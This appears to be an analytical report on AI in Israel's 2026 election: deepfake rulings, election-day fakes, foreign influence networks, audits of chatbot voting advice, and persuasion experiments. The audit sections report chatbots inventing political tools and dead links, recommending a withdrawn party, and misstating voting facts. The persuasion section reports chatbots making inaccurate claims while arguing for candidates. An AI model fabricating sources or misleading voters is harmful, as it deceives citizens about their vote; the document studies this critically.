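Until the summer of 2026, the Central Elections Committee had to judge AI-made propaganda by laws written long before such material existed. New labelling rules from the committee's chairman, Supreme Court justice Noam Sohlberg, took effect on 26 July. According to The Yeshiva World's *AI ELECTION RULES*, they cover campaign material first published on or after that date, and a publisher who omits a required label may be breaking the law.

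The labelling requirement applies only when someone has created or materially altered the depiction of a person, place, event, document or object in a way that viewers could mistake for authentic documentation. This is narrower than Kennedy's description, which said that all AI-generated posts had to carry a label. The rule covers a lifelike video of a meeting that never happened, but not the baby with Abbas's face.

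The rules also specify where the label goes, since a publisher could otherwise hide it. In an image or on paper, it must be prominent and readable. In a video, it must stay on screen as long as the altered content does, and in a sound recording, it must play at the beginning and end.

This design is sensible but has limits. The committee itself told Kennedy that a fake can leave a lasting impression even when it is labeled. The rules also work best on publishers with a name and a legal address. They do little to deter the operators of anonymous channels and nothing to deter foreign intelligence services.

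### Three rulings by the elections committee

Sohlberg's rulings on individual videos show what the law forbids and allows. He issued the first on the day the labelling rules took effect, and Israel National News' *Precedential ruling against AI election ads* (2026) described it as a precedent.

Bezalel Smotrich, the finance minister and leader of the Religious Zionist Party, had posted a video on Facebook in which Eisenkot shakes hands with Mahmoud Abbas, the head of the Palestinian Authority, and Mansour Abbas then joins them. Eisenkot's Yashar party and a non-profit association petitioned against it. A caption beside the video disclosed the AI editing, but Sohlberg held that this was not enough because of the caption's wording and because Facebook's layout meant users would not always notice it. According to Ettinger's *Drawing a Red Line* (2026), the video could mislead voters because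 the scene looked real and suggested a political tie between Eisenkot and Mansour Abbas that did not exist. It therefore broke section 13 of the 1959 law on election propaganda, which prohibits unfair interference with another party's campaign. Smotrich and his party had to delete the video from every platform they controlled.

The petitioners must have seen the video before the day of the ruling, so the new rules probably did not apply to it. The old law went further than a labelling duty would have, because it let Sohlberg remove a video that already had a label of sorts.

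On 6 August, after a petition from Likud, Sohlberg also ordered Eisenkot to take down a video. It showed Eisenkot walking past AI-made landscapes and soldiers, some fighting and others knocking on a door, apparently to tell a family of a death. According to Ettinger and Azoulay's *Sohlberg Orders Eisenkot to Remove Video with AI-Made Soldiers* (2026), the objection was to the use of the army's uniform, not to deception. Election law bars candidates from using public assets for propaganda, and Sohlberg counted the uniform as an intangible public asset. The soldiers were a significant part of the message and linked Eisenkot to the army. By that reasoning, using hired actors in uniform would also have been unlawful.

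In the third ruling, on 1 October, Sohlberg instead rejected two petitions against an AI video published by Smotrich and his party. It shows police dragging the president of the Supreme Court, Isaac Amit, and the attorney general, Gali Baharav-Miara, through burning streets as they hold signs against Smotrich. According to Ettinger's *Sohlberg on Smotrich's AI Video* (2026), Sohlberg wrote that the video was in very bad taste and hard to watch, since it depicted people he knew, but that he had no legal ground to ban it, so voters would have to judge it.

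The difference between the two Smotrich videos is probably whether a viewer might believe them. A viewer could believe that one politician had secretly met another, but few Israelis would think that police had dragged the country's most senior judge through a fire. Survey respondents who had seen either video could truthfully say that they had come across AI used to harm or defame someone, so the 48.2% covers both lawful mockery and unlawful deception, in proportions that can't be determined.

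*The Message Is Allowed, the Pixel Is Forbidden* (2026), an opinion article on Walla, complained that the committee, while facing deepfakes, bots and influence campaigns, had to spend hours on whether a cannon visible for a few seconds in the background was a forbidden use of army property. The criticism has some merit. The ban on public assets is easier to apply than a test of deception, since a uniform is either there or not, and parties will naturally bring the petitions they can win.

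Politicians in both camps had to take material down. Besides Smotrich and Eisenkot, Yair Lapid and Yair Golan had to remove posts in September, according to Einhorn. This fits the survey's finding that exposure differed little between the camps, although the number of removals depends as much on who files petitions as on who posts misleading material.

### Election day

FakeReporter, an organisation that tracks disinformation in Israel, reviewed the false claims that circulated on 27 October and published its findings the next day. The claims had received more than 3 million views in total, according to Kahan's *Queues That Never Were, Ballots That Were Not Spoiled* (2026) in Ynet.

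More than 2 million of those views went to a single post on X, in which Netanyahu shared a report from Channel 14, a right-wing television station, about unusual crowding at polling stations in Arab towns. The report came with a picture of a mass of voters in Sakhnin. FakeReporter's researchers found that the picture was AI-generated. Coalition politicians, including the Knesset member Almog Cohen, and media figures such as Yinon Magal spread the post further. The researchers had to trace the picture's origin themselves, which suggests that it carried no clear label.

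The written claim is harder to dismiss than the fake picture, because turnout in Arab towns may well have been high, given the Arab parties' record result. If it was, the picture was made to alarm people about something partly true. In another post that day, Netanyahu told his supporters that Arab turnout was higher than usual, that right-wing turnout was low, and that they must go and vote. A survey respondent could reasonably describe this as false information or as a campaign appeal.

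Netanyahu also shared a Channel 14 report that someone was spoiling the ballot slips of right-wing parties, with a photograph of a crumpled slip and a call for voters to check theirs. It drew hundreds of thousands of views. The Central Elections Committee replied that a thorough check had found no evidence of systematic spoiling and that staff were dealing with isolated cases immediately.

Two other stories needed no sophisticated technology. An anonymous Telegram channel with 123,000 followers claimed that senior figures in Ra'am had brought a truck with 8 million shekels in cash to hand out to voters in envelopes. An account on X revived a story that the Druze spiritual leader, Sheikh Muwaffaq Tarif, had told his community to vote Likud. Fact-checkers had already refuted that story, which originated in an old message from Tarif thanking Netanyahu for helping the Druze in Syria.

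AI made the most-viewed item on FakeReporter's list more vivid, but its reach came from the prime minister's account. A stock photograph of a queue might have been nearly as effective.

### Foreign networks and the comptroller's audit

FakeReporter's election-day review also pointed to a network with suspected links to Iran. It is much harder to establish who was behind the accounts than to show that a picture is fake.

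The comptroller's report describes an earlier campaign by a network called Isnad, which tried to persuade Israelis to support ending the Gaza war on terms that suited Hamas. Between December 2023 and August 2024, its members drafted thousands of messages and ran between 300 and 1,000 fake profiles on X alone. In September 2024, Iran and Hezbollah sent Israelis about 5 million text messages containing a false emergency order to enter shelters.

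The comptroller's staff carried out the audit between July 2024 and January 2026, and the office published it in July, three months before the election. A Knesset subcommittee withheld parts of it for national security reasons. The audit's central finding is that Israeli officials had identified the threat in 2017, but Israel still had no national policy on it and no government body in charge as of March 2026.

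According to the report, the National Security Council discussed the problem in 2017, 2018 and 2022 without following through. The National Cyber Directorate sent the prime minister a plan in September 2024, at his request. Ten months later neither he nor anyone on his behalf had examined it, and his office forwarded it to the National Security Council only after the auditors asked. The council had meanwhile dropped its own plans because the directorate was active in the field. In August 2025 the directorate in turn left the matter to the council, deciding to deal only with influence campaigns that grow out of cyberattacks.

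The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, monitors foreign influence online, but the comptroller found that the overall picture was incomplete and that some campaigns might be going undetected. Researchers outside government who found a suspicious network had no official place to report it.

Removal figures don't show how platforms handled foreign influence, because the state attorney's cyber department did not record which requests concerned it. Security agencies and ministries sent the department about 8,600 requests to have content removed in 2021 and more than 106,000 in 2024, an increase due largely to the war. Platforms did not act on 15% to 25% of the requests the department passed on.

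Preparation for the election due in October 2026 started late. Neither the Shin Bet nor other agencies had begun work on it in July 2025, though the Shin Bet told the auditors in January 2026 that it had since started. The justice ministry was still relying on principles from 2019 for removing bots and fake accounts during elections, and had not updated them for AI.

Other official warnings followed that summer. The Knesset's research centre warned that AI made it easy to run thousands of fake accounts and to tailor false news to individual readers, according to Kahan's *The Knesset Warns* (2026). Wullman's article on the survey linked to a Ynet story whose headline reported an unusual police warning about bots, fakes and influence on the election. These warnings are about risk and should not count as evidence that large foreign operations took place.

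The communications and justice ministries had worked on regulating the platforms, the comptroller found, but without result, and compliance with Israeli removal requests remained voluntary. No Israeli rule required the technology companies to use safeguards like those they had used in other countries' elections. The association asked them to do so in an October appeal, Maariv reported.

### Where the survey and the record meet

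The survey responses and the documented cases are broadly consistent. Most respondents said they had seen false election information, and politicians and anonymous accounts spread it steadily during the campaign. About half said they had seen AI used to harm someone, and roughly one political post in seven involved AI. The prime minister and the finance minister both published fabrications, so voters could encounter them without coming across an obscure foreign account.

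The evidence on fake accounts is too limited to support or contradict the 56.8% figure. Investigators find networks one at a time, and the comptroller doubted that they find them all. No source counted online violence before and after the campaign, so the fear that 69% expressed is unconfirmed.

The number of people reached is also unknown. One X user can account for several views, and some of the 2 million views of the Sakhnin picture will have come from abroad or from automated accounts. For comparison, about 5.7 million Israelis cast valid votes.

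The effect on votes is even harder to establish. Sharon Haleva-Amir, a communications scholar at Reichman University, told Kennedy that election fraud can be investigated and reversed, but that no one will be able to know how AI affected this election. That may be too pessimistic in principle, since a platform could compare similar users who did and did not see a post, but no such comparison exists for this campaign.

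As a rough guide, a Knesset seat took about 47,000 votes, so the Sakhnin post would have needed to bring out one extra right-wing voter for every 42 views to gain one seat. That is a high rate for a social media post, particularly one probably seen mostly by Netanyahu supporters who were going to vote anyway.

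## Tests of what chatbots tell voters

Chatbots' answers to voters are easier to study than the effects of the campaign's fabricated videos and pictures, because anyone can ask the same question again and record the answer. Researchers call such a test an audit. Two Ynet writers and an Israeli company ran small audits before the October vote, and there are larger ones from Japan, Hungary and the United States.

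### One questionnaire, four chatbots

Two days before the election, Kahan's *A Moment Before the Ballot Box* (2026) reported in Ynet how ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok responded when given the same questionnaire of political positions and asked for a recommendation. The positions belonged to an imaginary voter who wanted a tough line on security combined with a regional settlement, a free-market economy, separation of religion and state, a constitution and a broad government.

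ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all picked out the same three of the 38 lists in the race: Yashar, Together and Yisrael Beytenu. The chatbots also distinguished the parties' promises from their records in office, which impressed Kahan.

The rankings were less uniform. Claude and ChatGPT ranked Eisenkot's Yashar first. Gemini ranked Together first, with a 92% match. Grok ranked The Democrats first and left Yisrael Beytenu out of the leading group.

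All four of these lists belong to the opposition bloc. The four chatbots' answers therefore matched on the bloc, but they gave this voter three different answers about which list to choose within it, a choice that voters also find hard.

Some of the disagreement is defensible. The questionnaire points to different choices on different issues, and a chatbot that gave most weight to security could reasonably choose a former military chief. Grok's choice is harder to justify because The Democrats are a social-democratic party and this voter wanted a free market. It makes sense only if Grok gave much more weight to religion, state and the constitution than to the economy.

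Gemini's 92% looks like the output of a voting advice application, although a language model can produce a plausible percentage without counting anything. Five full matches and one half match on the six elements in Kahan's summary of the profile would give 5.5 out of 6, or about 92%, but nothing shows that Gemini counted this way. Kahan attributed the differences to the models being probabilistic systems that give different weights to each word of a prompt.

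A second profile described a hard-right voter who wanted to destroy Hamas, strengthen Jewish identity and reform the judiciary, and who favoured a tough security policy and a free market. SunMedia, a Taiwanese news service that summarised the experiment from foreign reports, said ChatGPT and Grok leaned towards Likud, the Religious Zionist Party and Otzma Yehudit, as most Israelis would expect. It said Gemini put Together in third place and Claude at one point recommended Blue and White, a centrist party that had withdrawn from the race.

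Whether Yashar or Together suits a security-minded liberal is debatable, but that last answer is wrong whatever the voter's views, because the list it named was not running. The account is second-hand, though, and does not describe how Claude came to name the party.

### Strangers and known users

Kahan's voter had a full set of opinions, but most people probably start with a shorter question. For *Even the Chatbot Is Sucking Up to Me for a Vote*, an opinion column that Ynet published on 3 October, Shahar (2026) asked the same four chatbots questions such as whom to vote for in 2026 and which Israeli party was best. She varied the language and her persona, and used both new accounts and subscription accounts with a conversation history.

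With new accounts, all four chatbots almost always refused to name a party. Two of them also invented political diagnostic tools and indices, and supplied links that were dead or led to unrelated articles.

Shahar's own ChatGPT account contained months of her drafts and work questions, but she had never told it how she votes. It too refused at first. When she told it to answer from what it knew about her, it named Golan and The Democrats, citing liberal values, civil rights and social democracy. She then asked friends, acquaintances and colleagues to put the questions to their own accounts and send her the conversations. She concluded that chatbots that have information about a user give confident answers about which party suits that user.

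This is a good demonstration, but several things changed at once. In the columnist's own case, the wording changed along with the history, because she invited a guess in the second prompt. Subscribers may also get a different model from people with free accounts, and her friends are not representative of Israelis. To isolate the effect of history, a tester would need to ask the same model the same question on the same day, with memory on and then off.

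### Chatoptic's invented voters

The largest Israeli test came from Chatoptic, a startup that normally measures how visible brands are in chatbot answers. The Times of Israel's *AI chatbots are telling Israeli voters exactly what they want to hear*, which appeared after the association's survey and cites it, describes the method. Chatoptic invented 26 Israelis, including a farmer in the north, a young woman in Tel Aviv, and ultra-Orthodox and Arab voters, and gave each demographic details, fears and wishes. It then had these characters question ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity, Grok and Gemini, and analysed 7,051 citations from the answers.

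Pavel Israelsky, one of the founders, was surprised that the chatbots would not recommend a party when asked directly. He found that indirect requests worked, such as asking for examples of parties that put the cost of living at the top of their agenda.

The two requests differ slightly. It is a matter of record which parties campaign on prices, and a newspaper could list them without endorsing any. But a voter who cares only about prices will still read the list as advice, particularly if it names only two parties.

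According to the company, 84% of the answers rested on Israeli news sites and 4% of the sources were social media. Israelsky says this is because anybody can fill social media with invented posts and bots, while only reporters and editors can change a news site. This is a reasonable guess about how the systems choose sources, but counting citations doesn't test it. The Times of Israel pointed out that a news site can have its own political agenda, and gave the example of Channel 14, whose reports Netanyahu shared on election day.

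Chatoptic has a commercial interest in the finding that chatbots build political answers out of news articles, because it gives party campaign managers a reason to think they can influence those answers. Israelsky specialises in search engine optimisation and the newer field of generative engine optimisation, which means getting chatbots to mention a client. The 84% figure may still be right, but an academic audit would normally include the questions and scoring so that others could check it.

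### The Japanese audit

*Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?* (Miyazaki and Hall, 2026) is the most thorough audit of voting advice so far. It used the part of Japan's Lower House election on 8 February 2026 in which voters choose a party instead of a person, as they do in Israel.

The researchers built their voters by combining a few characteristics in every possible way. Each voter was a man or a woman, came from a city or the countryside in one of Japan's 11 electoral regions, and held either no stated opinion or a left-wing or right-wing opinion on one of 12 issues. That makes 2 × 2 × 11 × 25, or 1,100 voters. The researchers sent all of them to each model on each day of the campaign's final week, except that they lost two days of one model to technical errors, for a total of 36,300 queries.

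Each prompt was written in Japanese, listed eleven parties, and asked the model to search the web and pick one party. If the voter had an opinion, the prompt gave it in a sentence or two as the voter's most important issue. The model had to write only the party's name on the first line, and a program read that line. The five models were OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and two versions of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, one that searched only the web and one that also searched posts on X.

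Every combination occurs equally often, so comparing averages shows the effect of each characteristic. Sex shifted recommendations for the conservative Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), the main governing party, by 0.5 to 7 percentage points, while policy opinions shifted recommendations by 50 to 98 points. For example, supporting a change to the constitution raised the LDP's share by 50 to 68 points, depending on the model.

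The five models mostly recommended the Japanese Communist Party to voters who gave left-wing opinions. The table shows how much each opinion raised the party's share of recommendations compared with voters who gave no opinion, with the lowest and highest results among the models.

| The voter's left-wing opinion | Change in the Communist Party's share, in points |
|---|---|
| Ban corporate donations to politicians | +34 to +100 |
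| Keep the pacifist constitution as it is | +37 to +98 |
| Be wary of an espionage law | +57 to +92 |
| Spend on welfare instead of more defence | +58 to +87 |
| Replace nuclear power with renewables | +28 to +91 |
| Let married couples keep separate surnames | +9 to +48 |
| Accept more foreign workers | −7 to +6 |
| Abolish the consumption tax on food | −7 to +6 |

The last two rows show exceptions that the paper's title leaves out. The models hardly ever recommended the Communists to a voter who wanted cheaper food. Six of the eleven parties wanted to cut that tax permanently or abolish it, so the models had many others to choose from.

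On the other issues the result is strange, because at least one other party shared each of the Communists' left-wing positions, usually the Social Democratic Party and often Reiwa Shinsengumi, a party of the radical left. A voting advice application would have reported a tie, but the models nearly always favored the Communists.

When given no opinion, GPT-4o Mini and both versions of Grok recommended the LDP in 41% to 50% of cases, and four of the five models named the Communists less than 2% of the time, so the models did not simply favour the left.

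### Did the sources cause it?

Miyazaki and Hall attribute the pattern to which websites the models can read. Many Japanese newspapers use technical instructions on their sites to keep AI companies' programs out, mainly to protect copyright. The Communist Party keeps its whole website open to these programs, including its daily newspaper, *Shimbun Akahata*. The party's site was the second most cited by GPT-5 Mini and by the version of Grok that searched only the web.

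The researchers also showed the models 30 web addresses and asked whether each was news or public relations, repeating the task 100 times in shuffled order. The models almost always recognised newspapers and broadcasters but sometimes labelled party pages as news. *Akahata* is hard even for people to classify, because it has a masthead, signed editorials and news reports laid out like those in other newspapers.

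*Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor*, an account from Stanford University's Asia-Pacific research centre (APARC), presents this explanation as settled. The explanation is plausible, but two of the paper's results count against it.

The first is Grok, whose web-only version drew mostly on national newspapers in 48% of its answers, the highest share of any model, and cited the business daily *Nikkei* more than any other site. The two versions of Grok produced the largest effects on the constitution and on corporate donations, yet Grok should have been among the least affected models if reliance on party propaganda caused the recommendations.

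The second comes from a repeat after the election, in which the researchers switched web search off, so the models could not take their answers from pages they had just opened. The effect weakened a lot for GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash but not for GPT-4o Mini or Grok. The researchers also tested newer and more powerful models. Averaged over all left-wing opinions, GPT-5.4 raised the Communists' share by 56 points with search and 60 without, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 43 with search and 42 without.

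Open party pages could still influence the models through training, if they make up a large part of the Japanese political text that companies use. Or the models may have learned from decades of writing that the Communist Party is the best-known defender of the pacifist constitution, because it is the oldest and most familiar of the three. Miyazaki and Hall leave separating the effects of training from those of search to future work. Their appendix describes the link between left-wing views and the Communists as a structural feature of the models, a description that fits the evidence better than the opening summary does.

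The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026) describes an analysis in which all the most popular chatbots tended to favour certain parties when asked for voting advice.

### Hungary, where the right answer was known

Nobody can prove that Yashar was the wrong recommendation for Kahan's voter. The Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties), a Berlin-based group, avoided this problem before Hungary's election on 12 April 2026. Its *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026) describes voters whose opinions exactly matched a party's official positions, taken from Voksmonitor, a Hungarian voting advice application. Each of these voters should be recommended the party whose positions they share.

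The researchers made five such profiles and ran each ten times in the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, using clean browser sessions in Hungarian. This produced 200 answers, half to prompts asking whom to vote for and half to prompts asking for a percentage match with each party. The preliminary report covers the profiles of the two leading parties, the governing Fidesz and its challenger Tisza.

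| Request for voting advice, ten runs each | Named the matching party as the best fit | Mentioned Tisza at all |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Fidesz profile | 50% | 10% |
| ChatGPT, Tisza profile | 0% | 20% |
| Gemini, Fidesz profile | 100% | 50% |
| Gemini, Tisza profile | 10% | 70% |

Ten runs is a small sample. If ChatGPT had a one-in-four chance of naming Tisza in each run, it would still never name the party in about 6% of ten-run tests. But the gap between Gemini's ten out of ten for Fidesz and one out of ten for Tisza is far too wide to be luck.

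In half of its answers to the Tisza voter, ChatGPT described the Democratic Coalition as the closest match. Polls gave that small party no real chance of passing Hungary's 5% threshold, so anyone who followed the advice would probably have wasted their vote. Simon, writing for Liberties in *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?*, notes that Tisza went on to win a two-thirds majority. She does not argue that chatbots affected that result, but is concerned about their effect on a closer election.

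All of both chatbots' answers to the Tisza voter also included parties that were not running. This suggests that the systems relied on old information about Hungarian politics that included little about Tisza, though Liberties did not test the cause. Claude's recommendation of Blue and White looks like the same mistake. The chatbots in the Israeli test otherwise handled new parties better, and three out of four found both Yashar and Together.

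The percentages were no more reliable. Given the same prompt for the Fidesz voter, ChatGPT once gave the Hungarian Socialist Party, which was not running, a match of 25–35%, and another time 60–70%. It never gave Tisza a percentage. Gemini sometimes placed nearly all the opposition parties equally far from the Fidesz voter, despite their differences.

The Guardian covered the research on 21 July under a headline that called the advice inaccurate and unreliable, according to the aggregator AInauten News. That description fits the results for Tisza, but Gemini handled the Fidesz voter perfectly, so a Fidesz supporter who tried it would have had no reason to distrust it.

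### Who gets a refusal

The Israeli tests seem to contradict each other, because the same four chatbots refused Shahar's anonymous accounts at the start of October but ranked parties for Kahan three weeks later. The Japanese figures may explain the difference.

When the voter gave no opinion, GPT-5 Mini refused to choose a party 55% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 66%. When the prompt included an opinion, Gemini almost never refused, and GPT-5 Mini refused in 16% of left-wing cases and 21% of right-wing ones. Claude Opus 4.6, in the later test without web search, refused every query without an opinion, though there were only four, and none of those with one. This is the same direction as the other two models. Unlike Shahar's question, Kahan's questionnaire gave the chatbots many opinions to match to a party.

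Refusals also depend on the company. Neither version of Grok 4.1 Fast refused anyone in Japan, with or without an opinion. Access to search can matter too. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96 of 100 voters when it could not search.

A chatbot's refusals can favour one side. GPT-5 Mini refused about 38% of voters who wanted fewer foreign workers and 37% of those who wanted stricter rules on permanent residency, well above its average of 20%, even though several Japanese parties shared those views.

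Studies differ in what they count as a refusal. Miyazaki and Hall classified each answer by its opening alone, so they counted a party's name followed by a disclaimer as a recommendation, and a polite refusal followed by a comparison of parties as a refusal. Liberties read whole answers and found that chatbots often declined to advise and then ranked parties or described the closest match. It counted these answers as advice, and a voter would probably agree, but many would have been refusals under Miyazaki and Hall's rule. Simon suspects that the cautious opening makes the rest of the answer more convincing.

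### When, where and how to vote

Election officials publish the correct answers to questions about the voting process. Several American groups tested chatbots on such questions before the midterms on 3 November 2026 and found error rates ranging from zero to more than a third.

States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) tested ChatGPT and the AI answers in Google Search. In autumn 2025, the group found factual errors in 8.2% of 281 ChatGPT answers and 6.9% of 216 Google answers. In January and February 2026, it collected 402 more answers and found no errors.

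The improvement is probably real, but the zero overstates it. On about 2 February, partway through the second round, Google began replacing its written summaries of election topics with lists of links. At least 79 of the 402 answers were such lists, which contain no sentences that could be wrong.

Correct answers could also be incomplete. ChatGPT gave an incomplete list of candidates 89% of the time when asked who was running for governor. It mentioned the state's official election website in only 39% of its answers. The exception was the question about the nearest polling place, where it mentioned the site 88% of the time, presumably because it could not know the voter's address.

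The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, ran a broader test. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), it asked six chatbots 20 questions about each of ten states, in English and Spanish, and collected 2,400 answers. Fifteen of the 20 were ordinary voters' questions, and five raised past controversies or disputed claims.

ISD rated 6% of the answers to ordinary English-language questions as inaccurate, 6% as outdated and 16% as incomplete or unclear. It considered the inaccurate and outdated answers, 12% in all, capable of seriously misleading a voter. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave 4 November as election day, a day late. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the most accurate of the six.

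In an October test of seven chatbots, which McQue described for NPR, 14% of answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. This is close to ISD's 12%, so an American who asked a typical chatbot about voting logistics that autumn probably had about a one in eight chance of getting a wrong or outdated answer.

The highest figure is from Forum AI, which asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Forum AI also reported that 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, though many newspaper articles might also fail by that standard.

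| Test | Questions | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United, autumn 2025 | Voting procedures and candidates | A factual error | 7% to 8% |
| States United, early 2026 | Voting procedures and candidates | A factual error | 0% |
| Bloomberg Government on Forum AI, May 2026 | Elections in the news | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| ISD, September 2026 | Voting procedures, in English | Inaccurate or outdated | 12% |
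| McQue, October 2026 | Voting logistics | Wrong or outdated | 14% |

Much of the variation in the results comes from the questions. A registration deadline is one fact on one official page, while an answer about a disputed election abroad may contain twenty claims, and an error in any of them can make the whole answer count as wrong. The results also depend on which chatbots were tested, and States United tested only two.

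Israel has fewer such rules for chatbots to get wrong, because it has one election day and one national ballot, and citizens do not register state by state. The American error rates would probably overstate how often chatbots give wrong answers to Israelis who ask when to vote. The incomplete lists of candidates for governor are a closer comparison for questions about which party lists are running.

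### Why the answers differ

Chatbots can give two people different advice because of the wording of the prompt, the material the system retrieves, the information it has about the user, or chance.

In the Japanese data, the supposedly left-wing statement on foreign workers said that labour shortages were bankrupting companies and that more workers were needed to keep the economy going, which an employer might also say. Given this statement, GPT-5 Mini recommended the conservative LDP 72 points more often than it did for a voter with no opinion. The result might have been quite different if the statement had been about migrants' rights. The statement on permanent residency, which called harsh treatment of foreigners discrimination, raised the Communists' share of the same model's recommendations by 77 points.

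A question can also contain a party's message. EDMO, a European network of fact-checkers and researchers, asked four chatbots whom to vote for in Hungary if one did not want Brussels to take away the extra monthly pension payments. Answering with a party's name implies that Brussels might do so, and a better answer would address that claim first.

With everything else held the same, giving Grok access to posts on X as well as the web lowered the LDP's share by 1.4 points and the Communists' by 1.0, and raised Reiwa's by 1.9. These shifts are small compared with the effect of a stated opinion. Retrieval matters much more for facts that change during a campaign. If a party withdraws after a model's training text was written, the model can report the withdrawal only by looking it up.

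The information a chatbot has about its user is the least studied of the four. In the Japanese results, a voter's sex and region made little difference, but a single opinion could move the recommendations by dozens of points. A long chat history may reveal such opinions, for example about religion, the courts or the war. Through months of drafts and questions, Shahar may have unknowingly given ChatGPT opinions that influenced its answer, even if she never told it how she votes.

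States United tried to measure something similar with a Google account that had a history of browsing sites sceptical of elections. The comparison failed because Google had just changed its format, and all 79 answers to that account were lists of links. Chara Podimata, a professor at MIT, leads a project that documents what the main AI systems tell different kinds of users about elections. When the New York Times covered the project in September, she said that knowledge of these differences was limited, according to MIT News' *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*.

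A language model's answers depend partly on chance. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every possible next piece of text and then draws one, so a party with a probability of 60% comes up about six times in ten. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At 1, which Miyazaki and Hall used throughout, the model draws according to the calculated probabilities, and at lower values it favours the most likely piece more strongly. Each draw also affects the text that follows. Once a chatbot has written "Yashar", it will go on to give reasons for Yashar, which may sound as confident as those it would have given for Together.

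### One run and many

A single run can prove that something is possible, but it can't show how often it happens or whether one chatbot really differs from another. One answer in which Claude names a withdrawn party is enough to show that it can, and Shahar needed only one broken link to know that a chatbot had supplied one.

Take Kahan's first voter. Suppose that all four chatbots were secretly the same program, which put Yashar first 50% of the time, Together 30% and The Democrats 20%. The chance of all four giving the same first choice would be

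0.5⁴ + 0.3⁴ + 0.2⁴ ≈ 0.07

A journalist would see the chatbots disagree in 93 tests out of 100 and might well conclude that each had its own politics. The Japanese audit shows that the real chatbots do differ, but a single first choice from each isn't enough to establish that.

Repeating the same prompt solves this part of the problem. By the survey's margin-of-error formula, if a party comes up in half of the runs, the margin of error is about 31 percentage points after ten runs, 10 after 100 and 3 after 1,000. Ten runs, the number used in Hungary, are enough to distinguish a party that always comes up from one that hardly ever does, but not one that comes up 40% of the time from one that comes up 60% of the time.

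Running one badly worded prompt a thousand times gives a precise measurement only of the response to that wording. Even the Japanese audit has this limitation, because it varied the voters and the days but used one fixed statement for each side of each issue. Its results hardly changed from day to day, but the case of the foreign workers gives some reason to doubt that they would hold if the statements were reworded.

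A Hungarian project called *AI Information Map: Hungary* went furthest in this direction. It rewrote each of 20 questions in roughly 8,000 ways, in two languages, and collected about 320,000 answers from ten AI systems between June 2025 and April 2026. If evenly spread, that is 1,600 answers per question from each system, nearly all to different wordings. An average over so many versions is a poor guide to the answers any one version gets, but it comes much closer to what a whole population of voters would see, because voters word their questions differently.

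A similar Israeli audit could be smaller. Researchers could copy the platforms of the eleven lists that won seats, as Liberties did with Fidesz and Tisza, word each platform in ten ways, and run every version ten times in four chatbots. That would take 4,400 queries, about an eighth of the Japanese total. Repeating the queries in accounts with a conversation history would then show how much of Shahar's result came from the history and how much from asking a second time.

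## Experiments on how chatbots change votes and political knowledge

An audit shows what a chatbot writes to voters but not how they use it, and asking them afterwards is not much better. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) gives further results from AISI's survey of British adults around the 2024 election. Of those who had used a chatbot for political information, 40% felt that it had influenced their voting intentions. Like Bezeq's 13%, this figure measures perceived influence and does not establish that chatbots changed anyone's intentions.

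Comparing the votes of chatbot users and non-users doesn't show whether chatbots change votes either. If Israelis who asked ChatGPT voted for Yashar more often than other Israelis, the chatbot might have persuaded them, or undecided centrists might have been the most likely to ask. A pollster can adjust for age and past votes, but not for whatever doubt led someone to ask ChatGPT.

Random assignment removes this difficulty. Researchers choose at random which participants talk to the chatbot about politics, so the two groups have the same mix of ages, loyalties and doubts, apart from chance differences. If their average opinions differ afterwards, either the conversation or chance caused the difference, and larger groups make chance a less likely explanation.

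Random assignment does not make these experiments realistic. Participants talk to the chatbot because a researcher asked them to, and they usually state a preference a few minutes later instead of casting a vote. The researchers' instructions to the chatbot also matter a great deal. Some told it to argue for one side, while others had it answer questions or explain the parties' positions.

### Chatbots told to win votes

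The best-known persuasion experiments on real elections appeared in *Nature* in December 2025. According to Nature Asia's press release, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), David Rand and colleagues recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. Each participant stated how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, then talked to a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for one of them. The researchers told the chatbot to be polite, acknowledge the person's views and make its case with facts.

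AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point preference scale after about six minutes. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the pro-Trump chatbot also moved Harris voters towards Trump. People who already liked the chatbot's candidate became only slightly more favourable.

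AEI, an American think tank, adds that 3.9 points is roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements that researchers tested in 2016 and 2020. That puts the average advertisement at about one point. But six minutes is twelve times as long as a 30-second advertisement, so the advertisement has a larger effect per minute. Campaigns can also show advertisements to people who never asked for them.

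The researchers repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland and found larger effects. The Israeli news site Ynetnews reported in *AI bots sway voters four times more than campaign ads, studies show* that about one in ten participants there decided to support a candidate they had previously opposed, and that the American chatbots had persuaded one in 25 voters to switch sides.

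An average shift on a preference scale doesn't show how many people switched candidates. The one-in-25 figure, or 4%, appears to restate the 3.9-point shift as a share of people. Suppose 100 Trump voters start at 10 on a scale where 100 means certain to prefer Harris. The average rises by four points if every one of them moves to 14, though nobody has switched. It also rises by four points if five of them jump to 90 and the rest stay at 10, in which case five people have switched.

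When the researchers stopped the chatbots from using facts, the persuasive effect fell by about half, according to Ynetnews. The chatbots made some inaccurate claims despite instructions to stay truthful, and in all three countries those that argued for right-wing candidates made more of them. In a commentary that Nature Asia quotes, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai attribute this difference to imbalances in what the models "know".

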